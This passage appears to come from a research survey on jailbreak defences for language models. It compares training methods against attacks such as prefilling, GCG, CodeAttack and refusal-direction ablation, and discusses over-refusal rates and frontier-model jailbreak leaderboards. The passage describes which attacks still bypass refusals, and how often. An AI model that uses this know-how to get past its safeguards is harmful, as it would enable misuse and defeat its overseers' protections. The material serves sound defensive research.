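Training on harmful openings protected against prefilling but not ablation, and training with ablation protected against ablation but not prefilling. This is some of the clearest evidence that fixing one weakness can leave another. However, the two weaknesses may not be separate parts of the same gap, because prefilling changes the context and acts at later tokens, where the model has a different refusal region.

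Successful GCG attacks became rare only after both kinds of training. GCG searches for text to add to the prompt that makes the model likely to start its response by complying, so it may be able to exploit whichever weakness remains after only one kind.

Protection against CodeAttack also depended on the model. The full method cut the attack's success rate from 49.0% to zero in Llama 2 7B and from 89.6% to zero in Gemma 7B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral 7B. It protected Mistral much better against other attacks, cutting the success rate of GCG from 82% to 8% and of handwritten jailbreaks from 82.8% to 1.5%. CodeAttack therefore seems to use a part of Mistral's gap that this training didn't reach.

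Requests in other languages were less of a problem. Xie and colleagues tested harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam without training the models specifically on those languages. The requests' success rate fell from 20–29% to below 1% in Llama 3, and from 9–57% to 3–6% in Mistral.

### Training on one family of attacks

A more direct test is to train on one family of attacks and measure the others. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns which attention heads to rescale and by how much. Its harmful training examples came from plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, GCG prompts, or all three. The average rejection rate for attacks was 96.4% after training on plain requests alone, 98.3% for handwritten jailbreaks, 97.2% for GCG and 96.6% for all three. The narrower training sets therefore gave similar protection to the combined set, and over-refusal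 was also similar, between 10.1% and 11.4%.

*Snare* (2026) describes training against attacks that add a suffix to the request. The average success rate also fell for three other kinds of attack: from 38% to 4% for handwritten jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for a linguistic attack called DrAttack, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR.

Such transfer is only informative when compared with the effect of ordinary refusal training. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, a method called R2D2 trained Mistral on constantly updated GCG prompts. This reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 72.9% to 19.2%, but ordinary refusal training reduced it further, to 15.3%. The AutoDAN results are better evidence of transfer, because R2D2 reduced that attack's success rate to 27.4%, while ordinary refusal training left it at 50.1%. R2D2 also reduced the share of XSTest requests that the model answered,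 from 92.4% to 80.0%.

### Several independent refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build in backups, so that ablating a single direction no longer stops refusal. They repeat three steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction and all those found earlier from the activations of harmful requests.
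3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions after training raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When each training round removed only the newest direction, ablating all ten raised the rate to 97%. The first kind of training therefore gave the model ways to refuse that didn't depend on any of these directions.

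The earlier region "h₁ > 1 or h₂ > 1" is a simple example of such backups. A jailbreak has to lower both coordinates to 1 or below to leave the region, so adding the second condition shrinks the gap. This can make many attacks less successful, whether the original gap had one piece or several.

The next table compares this method with DeepRefusal. Each cell gives the average success rate of six attacks, followed by the share of 50 XSTest requests the model answered.

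| Model | Original | DeepRefusal | Independent mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2%, 72% | 1.9%, 60% | 1.0%, 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9%, 98% | 1.8%, 70% | 0.5%, 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9%, 98% | 2.5%, 34% | 1.1%, 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5%, 100% | 7.4%, 62% | 4.6%, 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5%, 94% | 2.7%, 72% | 1.1%, 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46.0%, 94% | 0.7%, 38% | 1.9%, 100% |

The training data contained no attack prompts, but Coalson and Hong used five of the six attacks, all but GCG, to choose which round's model to keep. GCG's success rate fell from 17.5–59.5% to 1–3% in the first five models.

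Coalson and Hong's training had two notable failures. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, down from 82%. Prefilling still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time in Llama 3 8B, although prompt attacks on the same model almost always failed. Xie and colleagues had found the same weakness in Llama 3 when they trained it without harmful openings. But in the two Gemma models and Qwen, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time after Coalson and Hong's training, so this weakness doesn't always need a separate fix.

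### Training on more varied failures

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the remaining failures come from narrow coverage, because removing one refusal direction mostly simulates direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code and replies in other languages. Their method is a form of latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts during training.

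The researchers add each of 64 vectors to the activations of harmful requests at layer 10 and record the average change at layer 20. The 64 changes form the columns of a matrix C. An optimiser then adjusts the vectors to maximise C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is larger when the changes are large, consistent across prompts and different from one another. For example, two changes of length 1 give √2, or about 1.41, if identical and 2 if perpendicular. Finally, the researchers train the model to refuse harmful requests with these vectors added, and to keep answering harmless ones as before.

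The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of replies, out of 100. CodeChameleon is another attack that hides requests in code. The last column comes from OR-Bench, a second benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | GCG | Multilingual | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
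| ReFAT | 5.7 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| DeepRefusal | 4.0 | 4.3 | 19.1 | 32.3% |
| Varied vectors | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

ReFAT and DeepRefusal protected well against GCG but offered little protection against CodeChameleon, and the pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Training with the varied vectors worked better against CodeChameleon, even though that attack wasn't used in training. This may be because some of the vectors made the model reply with code.

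These results are evidence against the idea that one refusal direction represents every escape, but they don't show that the gaps are separate, because a single connected gap can extend in many directions. Chen and colleagues found that the 64 most dissimilar vectors protected Qwen as effectively as a full set of 512, and more effectively than a single vector aimed at a fixed harmful reply. They conclude that variety matters more than number, but they would need to test 64 similar vectors to separate the effects of variety and number. They note that adding vectors explores only straight-line directions near a model's activations, while real jailbreaks probably lie on a more complicated, curved surface.

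### Whether protection comes from refusing more

Over-refusal accounts for some of the protection but not all of it. When Xie and colleagues raised the ablation probability in Llama 3 from 0 to 0.3, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 46.7% to 0.8%, while over-refusal rose only from 20.0% to 23.5%. At a probability of 0.5, GCG's success rate was down to 2% and over-refusal was 28.5%. Raising the probability to 1 increased over-refusal to 49.5%, with little protection left to gain. Refusing more harmless requests also doesn't guarantee protection against an unfamiliar attack. Ordinary refusal training had an over-refusal rate of 39.5%, yet CodeAttack still succeeded 58.8% of the time.

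Steering shows a similar pattern. Joad and colleagues found that the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was largest at intermediate steering strengths and shrank at higher ones. Moderate steering can therefore be selective even if stronger steering makes the model refuse nearly everything.

The choice of benchmark can also hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests. ReFAT left Llama 3's compliance on XSTest almost unchanged in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues' version of ReFAT tripled the model's refusals on OR-Bench. The two groups trained the model separately, so the benchmark may not explain the whole difference. Yu and colleagues also included other XSTest examples in the training data, which may have taught the model to answer that style of question without keeping it from refusing other harmless requests.

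### Weak training can look like separate gaps

A held-out attack may keep working because the training was too narrow or too short. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the opening words of the refusals in its training data. Repetitive openings were associated with refusal features concentrated in few dimensions. More varied openings could spread these features out and make refusal harder to remove by ablation. A single direction that many attacks exploit may therefore come partly from repetitive training data.

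The length of training also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of Coalson and Hong's four strongest attacks fell steadily from 54.8% to 1.2% over seven rounds of training. If training had stopped earlier, some of the remaining failures might have looked like separate gaps.

Mistral's weakness to CodeAttack also seems to depend on the training method. The attack succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, but only 15.4% after Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations associated with harmful output. Circuit Breakers often makes models produce nonsense, so it may have blocked the attack without extending R.

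A direct test would be to search for a path between two jailbreaks' activations before any retraining, with the same precautions as in a path search between refusals. At every tested point on the path, the model would have to answer harmfully while an independent probe still detected a harmful request. Such a path would show that both jailbreaks lie in one connected gap, even if later training closed only part of it.

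### Failures in current frontier models

Companies' safeguards have become harder to defeat, but they still vary greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, compared four frontier models under identical conditions. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

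By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that still found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

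A universal jailbreak suggests that requests on many topics can avoid refusal in a similar way. It doesn't show that their activations lie in one connected gap, because the same change in wording could move different requests into separate gaps. If attacks take more effort, that doesn't show whether the gaps are connected either, because an attacker might need more time to find one small gap or one of several.

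These tests also measure whole systems, which may use separate filters in addition to the model's own refusals. A harmful request that a filter blocks could still produce an activation outside R.

Low success rates on fixed attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that attackers familiar with a defence can get past most existing guardrails. Simply trying more variations of a prompt also exposes more failures. Coalson and Hong tried up to 7,200 random variations of each harmful request and eventually got a harmful reply to 14% of requests from their retrained Llama 2 and 12% from their retrained Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% before retraining. Retraining therefore left some gaps, though random changes to a prompt reached them much less often.
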